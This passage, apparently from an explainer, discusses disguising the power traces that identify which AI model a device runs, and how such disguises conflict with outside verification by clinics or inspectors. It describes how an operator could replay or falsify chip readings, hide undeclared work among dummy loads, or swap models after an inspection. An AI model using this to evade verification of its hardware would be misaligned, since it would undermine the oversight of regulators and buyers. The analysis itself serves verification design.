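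If a disguise barely changes the adaptive attacker's accuracy, the owner should drop it and save the energy. Several weak disguises may do better together, but each new combination needs its own test.

### The conflict with outside checks

The traces that let an attacker identify a model can also help someone with a legitimate reason to check it. A clinic might want to confirm that a sealed device runs the model its supplier promised. Inspectors might want to know whether hardware is doing the work its operator declared. Gargiulo and Kulp favour an outside probe for this kind of check because an operator who controls the software can falsify a chip's own readings or replay old ones.

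A good disguise weakens that check. If an inspector compares the current with recordings of permitted work, as Kimpson did, random loads make the permitted work look more varied, so other work is easier to hide. Dummy work is worse, because the inspector can't easily tell it from undeclared real work.

An owner could offer to switch the disguise off during inspections. That would show which model the device runs at that time, but the owner could load another one afterwards.

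*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) outlines a different arrangement, in which protected hardware would take the measurements and sign them with a private key so that a verifier could confirm which device they came from. Confidential computing could also let a customer prove specific facts about a workload without exposing the code or data. In principle, a device could then prove its model's identity to the clinic while hiding its traces from everyone else.

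The clinic would then have to trust the protected hardware and whoever holds its keys, and would be less able to catch a false report with a power meter. That may be a reasonable trade-off for a home assistant. But if the operator has a strong motive to cheat, the buyer or inspector has good reason to insist on a device whose power trace they can still read.
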